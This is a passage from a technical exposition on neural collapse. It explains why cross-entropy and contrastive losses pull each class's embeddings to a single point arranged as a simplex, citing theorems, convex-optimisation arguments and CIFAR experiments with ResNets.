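Let s_i be the average cosine between u_i and the other vectors. The exponential function is convex, so the sum is at least (C − 1) exp(α(s_i − 1)), with equality when u_i makes the same angle with all the others. The function log(1 + (C − 1) exp(α(s − 1))) is in turn convex in s. Its average over the classes is therefore at least its value at the average of the s_i, which is the mean cosine over all pairs. Like the common cosine of an equal-angled arrangement, that mean cannot be below −1/(C − 1). Putting in this lowest value gives

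log( 1 + (C − 1) exp(−αC/(C − 1)) )

which is again 0.034 for α = 5 and ten classes. Only the simplex attains it, since every pair must have the same cosine and that cosine must be the lowest possible. Lu and Steinerberger also treat weight vectors that can move independently of the embeddings, up to a maximum length of α, and find that the best choice is still αu_i.

Both results require at least C − 1 dimensions, so that the simplex fits. In fewer dimensions, the bound of Graf and colleagues still holds, but no arrangement reaches it. The best positions are then hard to find in general, but Lu and Steinerberger prove that these positions spread evenly over the sphere as the number of classes grows with the dimension fixed. Each class still contracts to a point, because the averaging argument does not depend on the dimension.

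Graf and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with random cropping and flipping, and compared its cross-entropy loss with the theoretical minimum of 0.0000764. The loss was 0.000248 after 100,000 steps, and another 400,000 steps reduced it only to 0.000227. Part of the gap may come from the ReLU function at the end of the encoder, which makes every coordinate of an embedding zero or positive. The angle between two class means, measured from the origin, therefore cannot exceed 90 degrees, but a simplex for ten classes requires 96 degrees.

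### Whether descent can get stuck

Gradient descent could in principle stop at a worse solution than the minimum the theorem describes, because the penalised problem is not convex in the embeddings H and the linear layer W together. It is convex in H when W is fixed, but the scores contain the product of W and H.

At any stationary point of the penalised problem, where all gradients are zero, each embedding of class y minimises ℓ_y(h)/N + (λ_H/2)‖h‖² for the current W and b. This function is the same for every sample of the class and is strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser. All embeddings of a class therefore coincide at every stationary point, even one that is not a minimum of the full problem.

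The approach to that state is also easy to follow. If δ is the difference between two embeddings of the same class, Δz the difference between their scores and Δq the difference between their probabilities, then gradient descent with very small steps changes the squared distance at the rate

−(2/N) Δz·Δq − 2λ_H‖δ‖²

By convexity, Δz·Δq is never negative, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ_H t) even while W is changing, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. This can be slow. With λ_H = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, a gap that does not affect the scores takes about 14,000 steps to halve.

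The risk is therefore that optimisation gets stuck at a bad arrangement of the class means. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proves that every local minimum of the penalised problem is global when the classes are balanced and the embeddings have more than C dimensions. At these minima, the class means form a simplex ETF, or are all zero if the penalties exceed the threshold above. Every other stationary point is a strict saddle, where the objective curves downwards in at least one direction.

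The point where W, H and b are all zero is such a saddle if the penalties are below the threshold. Changing W alone leaves every score at zero, because the embeddings are zero, and only adds to the penalty. Changing H alone has the same effect. Changing both together changes the scores by the product of the two changes, and some joint changes reduce the loss by more than they add to the penalty.

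The proof extends this idea to all stationary points. A stationary point is a global minimum if the largest singular value of the gradient of the average loss with respect to the N columns of scores is at most √(λ_W λ_H). If that singular value is larger and some direction in embedding space is unused by both W and H, moving W and H together along that direction lowers the objective, because the loss falls by more than the penalty rises.

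With more than C dimensions, W always leaves a direction unused because it has only C rows. Gu and Shen (2024), in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K*, prove the case of exactly C dimensions, which the earlier paper had left as a conjecture. Probabilities sum to 1, so the entries of q − e_y sum to zero for every sample. This limits W to at most C − 1 independent directions at any stationary point, again leaving a direction unused. Hong and Ling note that the proof for more than C dimensions also works unchanged for classes of unequal size.

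Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, so it should reach a global minimum when the embeddings are free variables. This guarantee does not limit how long that takes. It also depends on a direct penalty on the embeddings, which ordinary weight decay does not impose.

### Training without a penalty

Without a penalty or a cap, cross-entropy has no minimum. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, study gradient descent with very small steps in this case, for balanced classes and no constants b_c. They assume that at some point the loss, summed over all samples, falls below log 2, which implies that the model classifies every sample correctly.

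From then on W and H grow without limit, and only their directions can converge. Ji and colleagues divide both by their joint norm and relate the possible limits to the problem of finding the smallest W and H for which every correct score exceeds every wrong score by at least 1. Each limit has the same direction as a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of that problem. The best solution is full neural collapse, with the class means in a simplex. Because the problem is not convex, other points also satisfy the conditions.

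Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes and one sample in each. Classes 1 and 2 point in opposite directions along one axis, classes 3 and 4 do the same along a perpendicular axis, and each class's weight vector equals its embedding. When the vectors have a squared length of 2, the loss per sample is 0.254, compared with 0.189 for a simplex with vectors of the same length. But the gradient is parallel to the current position, so gradient descent lengthens the vectors without turning them.

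But this arrangement is unstable. Tilting it slightly while keeping the total norm fixed lowers the loss, and Ji and colleagues prove that such a direction exists at every point that is not optimal for its norm. They conclude that descent leads only to the simplex. This conclusion is less secure than the corresponding one for the penalised problem, because the theorems on avoiding saddles apply to points where descent stops, and in this problem it never stops.

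The contraction within classes does not depend on that step. When λ_H is zero, the formula for the squared distance still implies that two embeddings of one class never move apart. The distances between classes grow without limit, so the trace ratio tends to zero. This collapse is only relative, because the embeddings of a class need not move closer together.

Collapse can also be extremely slow. In the example with the vertical gap, the trace ratio starts at 0.25. If the weight vectors start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and train along with the embeddings, the gap stays the same while the class means move outwards, and the ratio falls to 0.01 once the means reach (5, 0) and (−5, 0). By then the correct score exceeds the wrong one by 70, and the gradient is almost zero. Reaching this point takes more than 10²⁷ units of t, far longer than any real training run.

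Trained networks do not follow this calculation. When Ji and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay, distances within classes shrank relative to the overall spread during training. In a network, a change to the shared weights moves many embeddings at once, including in directions that the linear layer does not use. Gaps in those directions can therefore close or widen in ways that they cannot when each embedding is optimized freely.

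## Why contrastive losses pull a class to one point

Unlike cross-entropy, a contrastive loss has no linear layer shared by the samples of a class, so the best position for each embedding depends on the positions of the others. Collapse can still be the best arrangement for some choices of positives and negatives, but not for the one normally used in training without labels.

### The supervised contrastive loss

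Graf and colleagues studied the supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020. Each training step draws a batch of b samples, and every sample in the batch takes a turn as the anchor. The other batch members of the anchor's class are its positives. If the class has l samples in the batch, the loss for anchor z_i is

log( Σ_{k≠i} exp(z_i·z_k) ) − p_i

where p_i is the anchor's average similarity to its l − 1 positives. The sum runs over every other sample in the batch, including the positives. Similarity to a positive therefore raises the loss through the first term and lowers it through the second.

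Jensen's inequality settles which effect is stronger. The l − 1 same-class exponentials add up to at least (l − 1) exp(p_i). If n_i is the anchor's average similarity to the samples of other classes, their exponentials add up to at least (b − l) exp(n_i). The loss is therefore at least

log( l − 1 + (b − l) exp(n_i − p_i) )

Spreading out a class cannot reduce the term l − 1. It only lowers p_i, which raises the bound.

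For balanced classes, embeddings of fixed length ρ and at least C − 1 dimensions, Graf and colleagues prove that the loss summed over all possible batches is at least

Σ_{l=2}^{b} l M_l log( l − 1 + (b − l) exp(−ρ²C/(C − 1)) )

Here M_l is the number of batch-class pairs in which the class has exactly l samples in the batch. The loss equals this bound if and only if all representations of each class are at a single point and the C points form a simplex ETF.

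The proof cannot treat each batch separately, because different batches have different best arrangements. A batch with samples from only two classes has its lowest loss when those classes are at opposite points, whereas the simplex for three classes puts them 120 degrees apart. Graf and colleagues therefore add up the similarities over all batches before bounding them. With balanced classes, every pair of samples from different classes then has the same weight, and the similarities of all such pairs add up to

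‖sum of all embeddings‖² − Σ_c ‖sum of the embeddings of class c‖²

This expression is lowest when the first term is zero and each class sum is as long as possible. Vectors of fixed length have the longest sum when they all point the same way, so even the repulsion between classes favours collapse within each class.

Graf and colleagues checked the bound on a problem small enough to enumerate, with three classes of four points each on a circle. There are 167,960 possible batches of nine points, counting those with repeats. Gradient descent on the points reached an average batch loss of 12.12016, and the theoretical minimum is 12.12015.

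The supervised contrastive loss also has a closer link to cross-entropy. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with balanced classes, this loss has the same minimisers as a classification loss in which the class means of the batch replace the linear layer's weight vectors.

### Trained networks under the two losses

Graf and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 cross-entropy experiment with the contrastive loss, and also compared the two losses on CIFAR-100. For the contrastive runs, they scaled the embeddings to ρ² = 10, which is equivalent to dividing the similarities of unit vectors by a temperature of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive loss per batch of 256 was 824.731 after 100,000 steps and 824.523 after 500,000 steps. The theoretical minimum was 824.487.

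The contrastive loss was thus within 0.03% of its minimum, while the cross-entropy loss was about three times its minimum. This comparison makes the contrastive loss look better than it should, because almost all of the 824 comes from the log(l − 1) terms, which no arrangement can reduce. Per anchor, the contrastive loss exceeded its minimum by 0.00095 after 100,000 steps, and cross-entropy by 0.00017. After 500,000 steps, the excesses were 0.00014 and 0.00015. These figures don't show which network had collapsed further, because the two losses respond differently to the same spread.

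The angles between embeddings are better evidence. On both datasets, the contrastive network's embeddings lay closer to their class means than the cross-entropy network's did, and its class means were closer to a simplex. Longer training narrowed the difference. By 500,000 steps, the cross-entropy networks had moved noticeably nearer the optimum, especially on CIFAR-100, while the contrastive networks had barely changed but were still closer to it.

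Graf and colleagues also trained networks with cross-entropy while keeping the linear layer fixed in a simplex arrangement. These networks had less within-class spread than ordinary cross-entropy networks, so learning the linear layer together with the encoder may be part of what slows cross-entropy down.

With augmentation, the contrastive networks had test errors of 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and 24.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.3% and 27.0% for cross-entropy. Without augmentation, the errors were 13.8% and 41.5%, compared with 16.4% and 41.8%. The losses differ in other ways besides how much collapse they produce, so these results do not show that tighter classes caused the lower error.

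Koromilas and colleagues made a similar comparison with ResNet-18, measuring the effective rank of the spread within each class, which is roughly the number of directions it occupies. Under cross-entropy it was 22.5 on CIFAR-10 and 96.4 on CIFAR-100, but under the supervised contrastive loss it was only 4.5 and 7.5. Effective rank does not depend on the size of the spread, but they also measured how far apart embeddings of the same class were, on a scale where zero means collapse. This measure was 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on CIFAR-100 under cross-entropy, and 0.10 and 0.34 under the contrastive loss, so classes were much tighter under the contrastive loss but had not collapsed completely.

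Contrastive training usually adds a projection head, a small extra network, between the encoder and the loss, and engineers discard it after training. Graf and colleagues left it out. With a projection head, the theorem applies to the head's output, and the encoder's embeddings may retain more variation within each class.

The two losses differed most when Graf and colleagues randomly changed some of the training labels. They counted the steps each network needed to classify every training image by its assigned label, fitting a linear layer on top of the contrastive encoder. For cross-entropy, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the share of changed labels. For the contrastive loss, it grew faster than proportionally, and on CIFAR-10 the network could no longer fit all the labels once more than 80% had been changed.

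The theoretical minimum is the same for random labels as for correct ones, so the difference must lie in how hard the minimum is to reach. Graf and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of sample pairs that the loss pulls together. Under cross-entropy, a wrong label adds a constraint on one image, but under the contrastive loss it pulls that image toward every other image with the same label. CIFAR-10 has about 125 million same-class pairs, ten times as many as CIFAR-100, where the contrastive network did not fail in this way. This fits the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

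### A bound for any number of negatives

The theorem of Graf and colleagues covers one loss and balanced classes, and the number of negatives depends on the batch. Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound for a family of losses, with any number k of negatives and classes of any size. Their loss for an anchor z is

ψ( z·(z₁⁻ − z⁺), …, z·(z_k⁻ − z⁺) )

where ψ is strictly convex and strictly increasing in each argument. InfoNCE belongs to this family. As before, no embedding may be longer than 1. The positive has the same class as the anchor, and each negative is an independent draw from its own class.

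The proof begins by fixing the classes of the anchor and the negatives and averaging over all samples with those labels. By Jensen's inequality, the average of ψ is at least ψ evaluated at the average of its arguments. An anchor from class i and a negative from class j are independent, so their average similarity is the inner product of the class means, μ_i·μ_j. The average similarity between the anchor and the positive is at most 1, because no embedding is longer than 1. Since ψ is increasing, replacing that average with 1 can only lower the result.

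Let λ_i be the proportion of the data in class i. With whole-dataset negatives, averaging over the labels shows that the loss is at least

G(M) = Σ λ_i λ_{j₁} … λ_{j_k} ψ( μ_i·μ_{j₁} − 1, …, μ_i·μ_{j_k} − 1 )

where M is the matrix of class means and the sum runs over all choices of the anchor's class i and the negatives' classes j₁, …, j_k. For other-class negatives, the sum leaves out j = i and the proportions are rescaled to match.

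An arrangement attains this bound only if both inequalities hold with equality. Because ψ is strictly increasing, every anchor must have a similarity of 1 to its positive. Two vectors of length at most 1 can have an inner product of 1 only if they are the same unit vector, so each anchor must coincide with its positive. This does not imply collapse, because if training always pairs photograph 1 with photograph 2 and photograph 3 with photograph 4, the two pairs can sit at different points.

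Equality in Jensen's inequality supplies the rest. Because ψ is strictly convex, an anchor and a negative with given labels must always have the same similarity. Whole-dataset negatives sometimes come from the anchor's own class, so any two independent samples z and z′ of that class must have a constant inner product γ. Averaging over z′ gives z·μ = γ, and averaging over z as well gives ‖μ‖² = γ. The deviations u = z − μ and v = z′ − μ then satisfy

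u·v = γ − γ − γ + γ = 0

The average of (u·v)² is the trace of the square of the class's covariance matrix. This trace is zero only if the covariance is zero, which means every embedding equals the class mean. Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by noting that d + 1 mutually orthogonal vectors in d dimensions cannot all be non-zero. An arrangement therefore attains the bound if and only if all embeddings in each class are the same unit vector.

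When negatives come from other classes, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the positive is drawn independently of the anchor, from the same class. Any two samples of a class can then form a positive pair, so requiring the representations in each positive pair to coincide is enough to collapse the class to one point.

The conclusion requires ψ to be strictly increasing and strictly convex. The triplet loss sums max(t + α, 0) over the negatives, and this function is neither. With a margin α of 0.5, two loose clusters near opposite points have a triplet loss of zero, so tightening them does not lower the loss.

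### When attaining the bound minimises the loss

The bound depends on the class means of the embeddings, so different arrangements have different bounds. An arrangement that attains its bound can still have a higher loss than one that does not, because the second arrangement's bound may be lower.

Nguyen and colleagues minimise G only over class means of length 1 and conclude that collapse minimises the loss in all the settings they consider. This leaves out shorter means, which occur whenever the unit vectors of a class point in different directions. With whole-dataset negatives, shorter means can lower G, because a negative from the anchor's own class contributes the argument ‖μ_i‖² − 1, which is zero for a mean of length 1 and negative for a shorter one.

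With same-class positives, the conclusion is nevertheless correct. The anchor and the positive are then independent draws from the same class, so their average similarity is exactly ‖μ_i‖². Using this value in place of the upper limit of 1 gives a sharper bound, in which the arguments of ψ are

μ_i·μ_j − ‖μ_i‖²

For a negative from the anchor's own class this is zero, however much the class is spread out.

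The Gram matrix of the class means has μ_i·μ_j in row i and column j, so its diagonal entries are the squared lengths ‖μ_i‖². A symmetric matrix is the Gram matrix of some set of vectors exactly when it is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Raising the diagonal entries to 1 cannot make any eigenvalue smaller, so the resulting matrix is the Gram matrix of C unit vectors with the same inner products between classes as the original means.

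If μ_i was shorter than 1, this change lowers μ_i·μ_j − ‖μ_i‖² for every other class j, while the terms for the anchor's own class stay at zero. The bound therefore falls, and collapsing each class onto its new unit vector attains the lower value, so an arrangement with a class mean shorter than 1 cannot be optimal. A class mean has length 1 only if all the embeddings of the class are the same unit vector, so every optimal arrangement collapses each class to one point.

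This argument needs at most C dimensions, and C − 1 are enough because Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best Gram matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. The matrix can be found by convex optimisation.

### Augmented copies and whole-dataset negatives

The argument for collapse fails when the positive is an augmented copy of the anchor. The network can then give both the same embedding, with a similarity of 1, however far the anchor lies from the rest of its class. Spreading out a class no longer makes positive pairs less similar, but it does make anchors less similar to negatives from the same class.

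A simple calculation, separate from the results of Nguyen and colleagues, shows that collapse can then be worse than spreading out. Take two equally common classes and a very large number of whole-dataset negatives, and suppose every anchor coincides with its augmented copy. The InfoNCE loss for anchor z approaches

log( 1 + average of exp(z·z⁻ − 1) )

If the classes collapse onto opposite points, half the negatives have similarity 1 to the anchor and half have similarity −1. The loss is

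log(1.5 + 0.5e⁻²) ≈ 0.450

No other collapsed arrangement of two classes does better. If each class instead spreads evenly round a circle, the similarity is cos θ, with every angle θ equally likely. The average of exp(cos θ) is I₀(1) ≈ 1.266, a value of the modified Bessel function, and the loss is

log(1 + I₀(1)/e) ≈ 0.382

Spreading out also gives a lower loss with a single negative, 0.362 compared with 0.410. These results are consistent with the bound. On the circle, both class means are at the origin, so G with many negatives is log(1 + 1/e), or about 0.313, which is below 0.382.

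The loss on the circle depends only on where the embeddings are, not on their classes. It would therefore be the same whether the classes were completely mixed or one filled the left half and the other the right half. In the second case, a linear layer could tell the classes apart, although the trace ratio would be about 1.5.

More dimensions allow the embeddings to spread out further. Placing four photographs, two from each class, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron gives a loss of 0.370. This agrees with the known optimum for self-supervised losses, described by Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*. With N instances and at least N − 1 dimensions, that optimum is a simplex with a separate corner for each instance, regardless of class. The supervised loss is lowest when the embeddings form a simplex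 with one corner per class. Lee and colleagues show that a suitable mixture of the two losses preserves some spread within each class.

Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images from three classes, once with negatives drawn from other classes and once with negatives drawn from the whole dataset. In both runs, the embeddings of each class nearly merged into one point. Both runs used same-class positives, including the one they describe as unsupervised, so the results agree with the diagonal argument but do not show what happens when augmented copies are the only positives.

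Collapse becomes optimal again if the positives are augmented copies of the same image and the negatives come only from other classes. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove that for balanced classes and at least C − 1 dimensions, every minimiser of this loss places all the embeddings of a class at one point and the class means in a simplex ETF. This loss has no term that pulls two different photographs of a dog together. Their embeddings coincide because the loss pushes each of them away from every other class. As in the proof of Graf and colleagues, classes are furthest apart on average when their means are as long as possible, which requires the embeddings within each class to coincide.

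The four combinations compare as follows, for freely movable embeddings with enough dimensions.

| Positive | Other-class negatives | Whole-dataset negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of the class | Collapse is optimal | Collapse is optimal |
| Augmented copy of the anchor | Collapse is optimal | Spreading out can be better |

### How close self-supervised training comes

Training without labels has to use augmented copies and whole-dataset negatives, yet the resulting networks often group images by class. Luthra and colleagues offer a partial explanation by comparing two losses that differ only in their negatives. The self-supervised loss contrasts the anchor with all other samples, and the supervised version leaves out samples of the anchor's own class. For any network and C balanced classes, the self-supervised loss is at least as large as the supervised version, and larger by at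 most

log( 1 + e²/(C − 1) )

The proof compares the same-class terms that the self-supervised loss adds with the other-class terms that both losses contain. With C classes, there are at most 1/(C − 1) times as many added terms as other-class terms. Each term is the exponential of a cosine, so it lies between 1/e and e, and no term is more than e² times another. The gap between the two losses is therefore at most about 0.60 for ten classes, 0.072 for a hundred and 0.007 for a thousand.

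These figures are for a loss that uses the cosines directly. A temperature of 0.1, as in the experiments of Graf and colleagues, would turn e² into e²⁰ and raise the limit for a hundred classes from 0.072 to about 15. Mini-batches also raise the limit. For a hundred classes and batches of 1,024, the batch version of the theorem allows a gap of about 0.55, even with the best choice of its free parameter.

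Even a small gap does not imply collapse. The inequality holds for every division of the same data into C equal classes, including random divisions, and the embeddings can be collapsed for all of these divisions at once only if they are all identical. Luthra and colleagues also caution that two losses with similar values may have quite different minimisers.

In a calculation for a hundred classes, moving from full collapse to one large simplex of separate instances raises the supervised version of the loss by only 0.010 and lowers the self-supervised version by about 0.007. The two losses change in opposite directions even though their values never differ by more than 0.072.

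Luthra and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders for 2,000 epochs with each loss. For pairs of classes, they divided the within-class variance by the squared distance between the class means. This ratio fell substantially with other-class negatives but only modestly with self-supervised training. When they counted only the variance along the line between the two means, self-supervised training reduced the ratio about tenfold, so much of the remaining spread was in directions that matter little for telling the two classes apart. The pseudoinverse measure ignores similar spread.

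Luthra and colleagues also found a difference when they classified test images by the nearest class mean, estimated from 100 labelled examples per class. Networks trained with other-class negatives reached 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.8% on CIFAR-100. The self-supervised networks, whose classes formed usable clusters without collapsing, reached 85.3% and 57.3%.

### Why batches need reshuffling

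The theorems apply to a loss averaged over all combinations of samples, but training computes the loss on mini-batches. With cross-entropy, every batch uses the same linear layer, which gives the samples of a class a common target. A contrastive loss compares only samples in the same batch, so if each batch always contains the same samples, two samples in different batches never affect each other's loss directly.

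Suppose two classes, A and B, are each split evenly between two fixed batches. In the first batch, all samples of A are at (1, 0) and all samples of B are at (−1, 0). In the second batch, the positions are reversed. Each batch has the lowest possible loss, because its two classes are collapsed and opposite. But over the whole dataset, half of each class is at (1, 0) and half is at (−1, 0), so both class means are at the origin and neither class has collapsed.

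In a real network, the batches also interact through the shared weights, and similar images tend to start out with similar embeddings. Both facts make such an outcome less likely but don't rule it out, since large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by randomly reshuffling all samples into new batches every epoch, a method they credit to Kini and colleagues (2024). In the example, samples of A from opposite ends would soon land in the same batch. Their low similarity would then raise the loss, and training would pull them together. Nguyen and colleagues used 3,000 images and batches of 512, so any two images would share a batch in about one epoch out of six, or roughly 170 times over 1,000 epochs.

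## Finding the best class means by convex optimisation

Once every class has collapsed to a unit vector, the contrastive loss depends only on the angles between the C class means. For classes of equal size, the angles that minimise the loss form a simplex. For unequal classes there is usually no formula, but Nguyen and colleagues show how to compute the angles by solving a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also global. A similar method works for cross-entropy if the classifier's weight vectors are included.

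### Replacing vectors with cosines

The direct approach is to minimise the bound G(M) over matrices M whose C columns, the class means, all have length 1. This problem fails both conditions for convexity, which are that the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted, and that the objective between any two solutions never rises above the straight line joining their values.

Two classes on a line show why. The arrangements (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are both optimal because each puts the classes at opposite points. Their average is (0, 0), whose vectors have length 0 instead of 1. The average also has a higher G. With InfoNCE and other-class negatives, G is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.127, for both arrangements and log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.313, for their average.

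The two optimal arrangements differ only by a rotation, which leaves G unchanged because G contains the class means only through their inner products. Nguyen and colleagues therefore optimise over the Gram matrix A = MᵀM, whose entry A_ij is the cosine between the means of classes i and j when both have length 1. Both arrangements in the example have A₁₂ = −1, so they become a single solution. The new problem is to minimise

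S(A) = Σ λ_i λ_{j₁} … λ_{j_k} ψ( A_{ij₁} − 1, …, A_{ij_k} − 1 )

over all symmetric, positive semidefinite matrices with ones on the diagonal. As before, the sum for other-class negatives leaves out j = i and rescales the proportions. With same-class positives, the diagonal argument in the previous section justifies fixing the diagonal at 1.

These matrices form a convex set. A matrix A is positive semidefinite if uᵀAu is at least zero for every vector u, and the average of two such matrices has the same property. Averaging also leaves a diagonal of ones unchanged.

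With three classes, each matrix can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the cosines A₁₂, A₁₃ and A₂₃. The permitted points fill a tetrahedron with bulging faces. Its corners, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), are the only arrangements that fit on a line. The other points on the surface are arrangements that fit in a plane, and points in the interior need three dimensions.

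### A unique solution with at most C − 1 dimensions

S is convex because ψ is convex and each of its arguments is an entry of A minus 1. S is also strictly convex, because ψ is strictly convex and any two different permitted matrices differ in an entry that appears with a positive weight in at least one term of the sum. This entry must be off the diagonal, since all permitted matrices have the same diagonal.

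A strictly convex function cannot have two minimisers, because the point halfway between them would have a lower value. At least one minimiser exists, since S is continuous and the set of matrices is closed and bounded. There is therefore exactly one best Gram matrix, A*.

The smallest eigenvalue of A* is always zero. If it were a positive number ν, we could subtract t = ν/(2(C − 1)) from every off-diagonal entry. This would lower the smallest eigenvalue by at most (C − 1)t = ν/2, so the matrix would still be positive semidefinite with ones on the diagonal, but all its cosines would be lower. Since ψ increases with each argument, S would be lower too, which contradicts the choice of A*. For three classes, the best point is therefore always on the surface of the bulging tetrahedron.

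A C × C Gram matrix with a zero eigenvalue has rank at most C − 1, so its vectors fit in C − 1 dimensions. An eigendecomposition recovers them. If A* = UΣUᵀ, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of the r positive eigenvalues and the columns of U are the corresponding eigenvectors, then the C columns of √Σ Uᵀ are unit vectors in r dimensions with the required cosines. If the embedding has more than r dimensions, the remaining coordinates can be set to zero. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the class means are unique up to such a transformation whenever the embedding has at least C − 1 dimensions.

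Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the very high-dimensional embeddings in common use may therefore waste storage and computation. This follows only if the training loss is all that matters. The theorem does not cover how easily a network reaches the minimum with so few dimensions, or whether its embeddings are useful for other tasks.

The same approach can also cover individual samples. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, minimise the supervised contrastive loss over the cosines between all n samples, with at least C dimensions. They prove that the matrix of cosines that minimises the loss is again unique and that every class in it has collapsed. Within a given dataset, the cosine between two classes depends only on their sizes. The result holds at every temperature.

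### Cases with a simple answer

Because the minimiser is unique, there is a short proof that the simplex is best when all classes have the same proportion of the data. In that case, exchanging the labels of two classes does not change S, so the exchanged matrix is also a minimiser and must equal A*. This holds for every exchange, so all off-diagonal entries of A* have the same value b.

Such a matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − b, repeated C − 1 times, and the eigenvalue 1 + (C − 1)b. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero only if b = 1 or b = −1/(C − 1). The first value puts all class means at the same point. The second has the lower loss because ψ is increasing, and it is the cosine of the simplex ETF. The proof uses only the strict convexity and monotonicity of ψ.

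With whole-dataset negatives, the simplex is not always optimal when the positive is not an independent draw from the anchor's class. With augmented-copy positives, the circle in the previous section has a lower loss than any arrangement of two classes whose means have length 1. Nguyen and colleagues present their result as the answer to the open question of whether the simplex is still optimal in this setting, but they compare only class means of length 1.

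When only some classes have equal sizes, the exchange argument still reduces the number of unknowns. Classes of equal size have the same cosine with each other and the same cosine with any given class outside the group. A dataset with a thousand classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, but at most three different cosines if the classes come in only two sizes. The zero eigenvalue gives one equation relating these cosines.

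If the encoder ends in a ReLU function, the angle between two representations cannot exceed 90 degrees. The loss is then lowest when the class means are at right angles to one another, whatever the class sizes. This requires C dimensions instead of C − 1.

### Evaluating the sum

S is convex but can still be impractical to compute, because it sums over every combination of classes for the anchor and the k negatives. With C classes, the sum has C^(k+1) terms, which is more than 10²⁴⁴ for three classes and 512 negatives.

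Most of these terms are repeats. InfoNCE adds up one exponential per negative, so the order of the negatives doesn't matter, only how many come from each class. If n_j negatives come from class j, one term can replace all the orderings, with the multinomial weight

k!/(n₁! … n_C!) · λ₁^{n₁} … λ_C^{n_C}

Three classes and 512 negatives then require 131,841 terms for each anchor class, which a computer can handle easily. Nguyen and colleagues use this kind of grouping in their proof about when small classes merge. With ten classes, grouping still leaves about 7 × 10¹⁸ combinations for each anchor class, which is too many to compute.

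Letting k grow without limit removes the problem. By the law of large numbers, the average of the k exponentials approaches its expected value, and the objective becomes

Σ_i λ_i log( 1 + Σ_j r(j|i) exp(A_ij − 1) )

Here r(j|i) is the probability that a negative comes from class j when the anchor is from class i. It equals λ_j for whole-dataset negatives and λ_j/(1 − λ_i) for other-class negatives. This objective has at most C² exponentials and is still convex in A. In the example below, its value differs from the exact value for 512 negatives by less than 0.0001.

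### Three classes, one twice as large

Suppose one class has half the data and two others have a quarter each. By the exchange argument, the large class has the same cosine a with both small classes. Let b be the cosine between the small classes. The zero eigenvalue means that the three vectors lie in a plane, so they can be written as

μ₁ = (1, 0), μ₂ = (a, √(1 − a²)), μ₃ = (a, −√(1 − a²))

The inner product of the last two is b = a² − (1 − a²) = 2a² − 1, which leaves a single unknown. (The two small classes could also coincide, with b = 1, but for the same a that can never have a lower loss.) With many other-class negatives, the loss is

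0.5 log( 1 + e^{a−1} ) + 0.5 log( 1 + (2/3)e^{a−1} + (1/3)e^{b−1} )

Once a is negative, lowering it further moves the large class away from the small ones but brings the small classes closer to each other. The loss is convex in a, because b is a convex function of a and the loss increases with both. Its minimum is 0.192, at a = −0.686 and b = −0.059. A simplex would give 0.201, and merging the small classes opposite the large one would give 0.240.

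The simplex does not minimise the loss, because the loss is not equally sensitive to all three cosines. At the simplex, a small change in a, the cosine between the large class and one small class, has 2.5 times the effect of the same change in b, the cosine between the two small classes. The three cosines of a simplex add up to −1.5, the lowest total possible for three unit vectors, so lowering one requires raising another. Lowering a slightly and raising b to compensate therefore reduces the loss.

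Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, develop this comparison into a general test. A simplex can minimise a loss of this kind only if the loss is equally sensitive to the cosine between every pair of classes. They show that the supervised contrastive loss fails this test when class sizes differ greatly and each batch contains every class. A variant designed for unequal classes gives each class equal weight among the negatives, but it also fails because large classes still supply more anchors and therefore carry more weight in the total loss.

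With negatives drawn from the whole dataset, the loss in the three-class example is lowest at a = −0.626 and b = −0.215, where it is 0.411, only 0.002 lower than for a simplex. Half the negatives of a large-class anchor now come from its own class, where collapse fixes the similarity at 1, compared with a quarter for a small-class anchor. The large class therefore loses more of its influence than the small ones, and the ratio of sensitivities at the simplex falls from 2.5 to 1.9.

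### Comparison with a trained network

Nguyen and colleagues tested these predictions in the ResNet-50 runs described earlier. The three classes had 1,500, 750 and 750 images, the embeddings had two dimensions, and each anchor had 512 negatives. They also solved the convex problem with CVX, a standard software package. The table compares their results with the minimum of the formula for many negatives.

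| Negatives | Source of the values | Large–small cosine | Small–small cosine | Angle between small classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-class | Formula | −0.686 | −0.059 | 93.4° |
| Other-class | CVX | −0.6889 | −0.0480 | 92.8° |
| Other-class | ResNet-50 | −0.6884, −0.6910 | −0.0485 | 92.8° |
| Whole-dataset | Formula | −0.626 | −0.215 | 102.4° |
| Whole-dataset | CVX | −0.6284 | −0.2105 | 102.2° |
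| Whole-dataset | ResNet-50 | −0.6301, −0.6271 | −0.2097 | 102.1° |

The trained networks are within one degree of the predicted angle in both cases. This is a demanding test in one respect, because the loss is so flat near its minimum that quite different angles would have raised it very little. The first CVX matrix is itself slightly inaccurate, since its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0015 and the exact solution must have an eigenvalue of zero.

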